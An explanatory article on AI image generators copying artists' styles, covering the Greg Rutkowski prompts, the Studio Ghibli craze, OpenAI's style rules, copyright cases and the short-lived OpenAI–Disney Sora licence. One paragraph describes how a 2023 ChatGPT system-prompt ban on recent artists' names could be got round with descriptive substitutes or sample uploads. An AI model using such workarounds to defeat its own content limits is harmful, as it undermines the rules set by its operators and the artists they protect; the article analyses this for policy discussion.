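A model learns styles the same way it learns objects. If thousands of captions contain an artist's name and the pictures share a palette and a way of drawing faces, the network learns to link the name with both. In 2022, users of Stable Diffusion put the name of the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski into tens of thousands of prompts, far more often than Picasso's. His name became less effective when Stability AI replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a different text encoder for version 2, although the company said it had not removed his pictures. Much of the effect had depended on what the old encoder had learned to associate with his name.

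The largest wave of imitation came in March 2025. Within a day of the launch of GPT-4o image generation, people were turning family photographs and internet memes into pictures that looked like frames from the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made one his profile picture, and the company had to limit use because of the load on its chips.

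OpenAI had said in its system card addendum that the model would refuse requests for the style of a living artist, but the company told reporters that it allowed broader studio styles. The distinction is odd for Studio Ghibli, because Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio and directed its best-known films, was alive, and a request for the studio's style produces much the same drawing as a request for his.

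An earlier rule was even easier to get round. ChatGPT's hidden instructions from October 2023 barred the names of artists who had worked in the previous hundred years, but told the chatbot to replace each name with an art movement, a medium and three adjectives describing the artist's style. Users can now also upload a sample picture and ask for another in the same style without naming anyone.

These limits are company policy, since copyright protects particular works and characters, not styles. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed, for now, a freelance artist's claim that Hachette had used AI to base covers for Sandra Brown's novels on his art. He had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his works, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. There is good reason to leave style free to imitate, since every illustrator learns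 by imitation. But the rule dates from a time when copying someone's style took years of practice and an imitator could make only a limited number of pictures. The law has no obvious remedy for an illustrator whose style anyone can now request by name, unless the training itself turns out to be unlawful.

### The Disney agreement

Companies can also settle such disputes with licences. When OpenAI released Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, rights holders had to object if they didn't want their characters in users' videos. Studios protested, and within days OpenAI promised them more control. On 11 December OpenAI and Disney announced a three-year agreement that would let Sora users make short videos drawing on more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. It excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney also planned to show a selection of the videos on its streaming service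 and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

The agreement lapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI closed Sora to save computing power. It had lasted little more than three months, too short to show whether fans wanted licensed clips or whether the filters could keep Mickey Mouse out of objectionable ones. We can therefore learn little from its end about whether licensing works, except that a licence tied to one product ends with that product. The deal may still help Disney in court, as evidence that companies will negotiate to use its characters and that Midjourney's unlicensed use deprives it of a market.

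Illustrators can't easily make a deal like Disney's. Disney could list its characters, and a filter can check for each one, but an illustrator's most valuable asset may be a style, which the law doesn't let them license. The payments illustrators do get are for training and usually come through a stock library. Shutterstock has supplied OpenAI with pictures and pays contributors from a fund, and Adobe pays a bonus to people whose stock pictures it used to train its Firefly generator. In both cases the library sets the terms, and the money is spread over a very large number of pictures.
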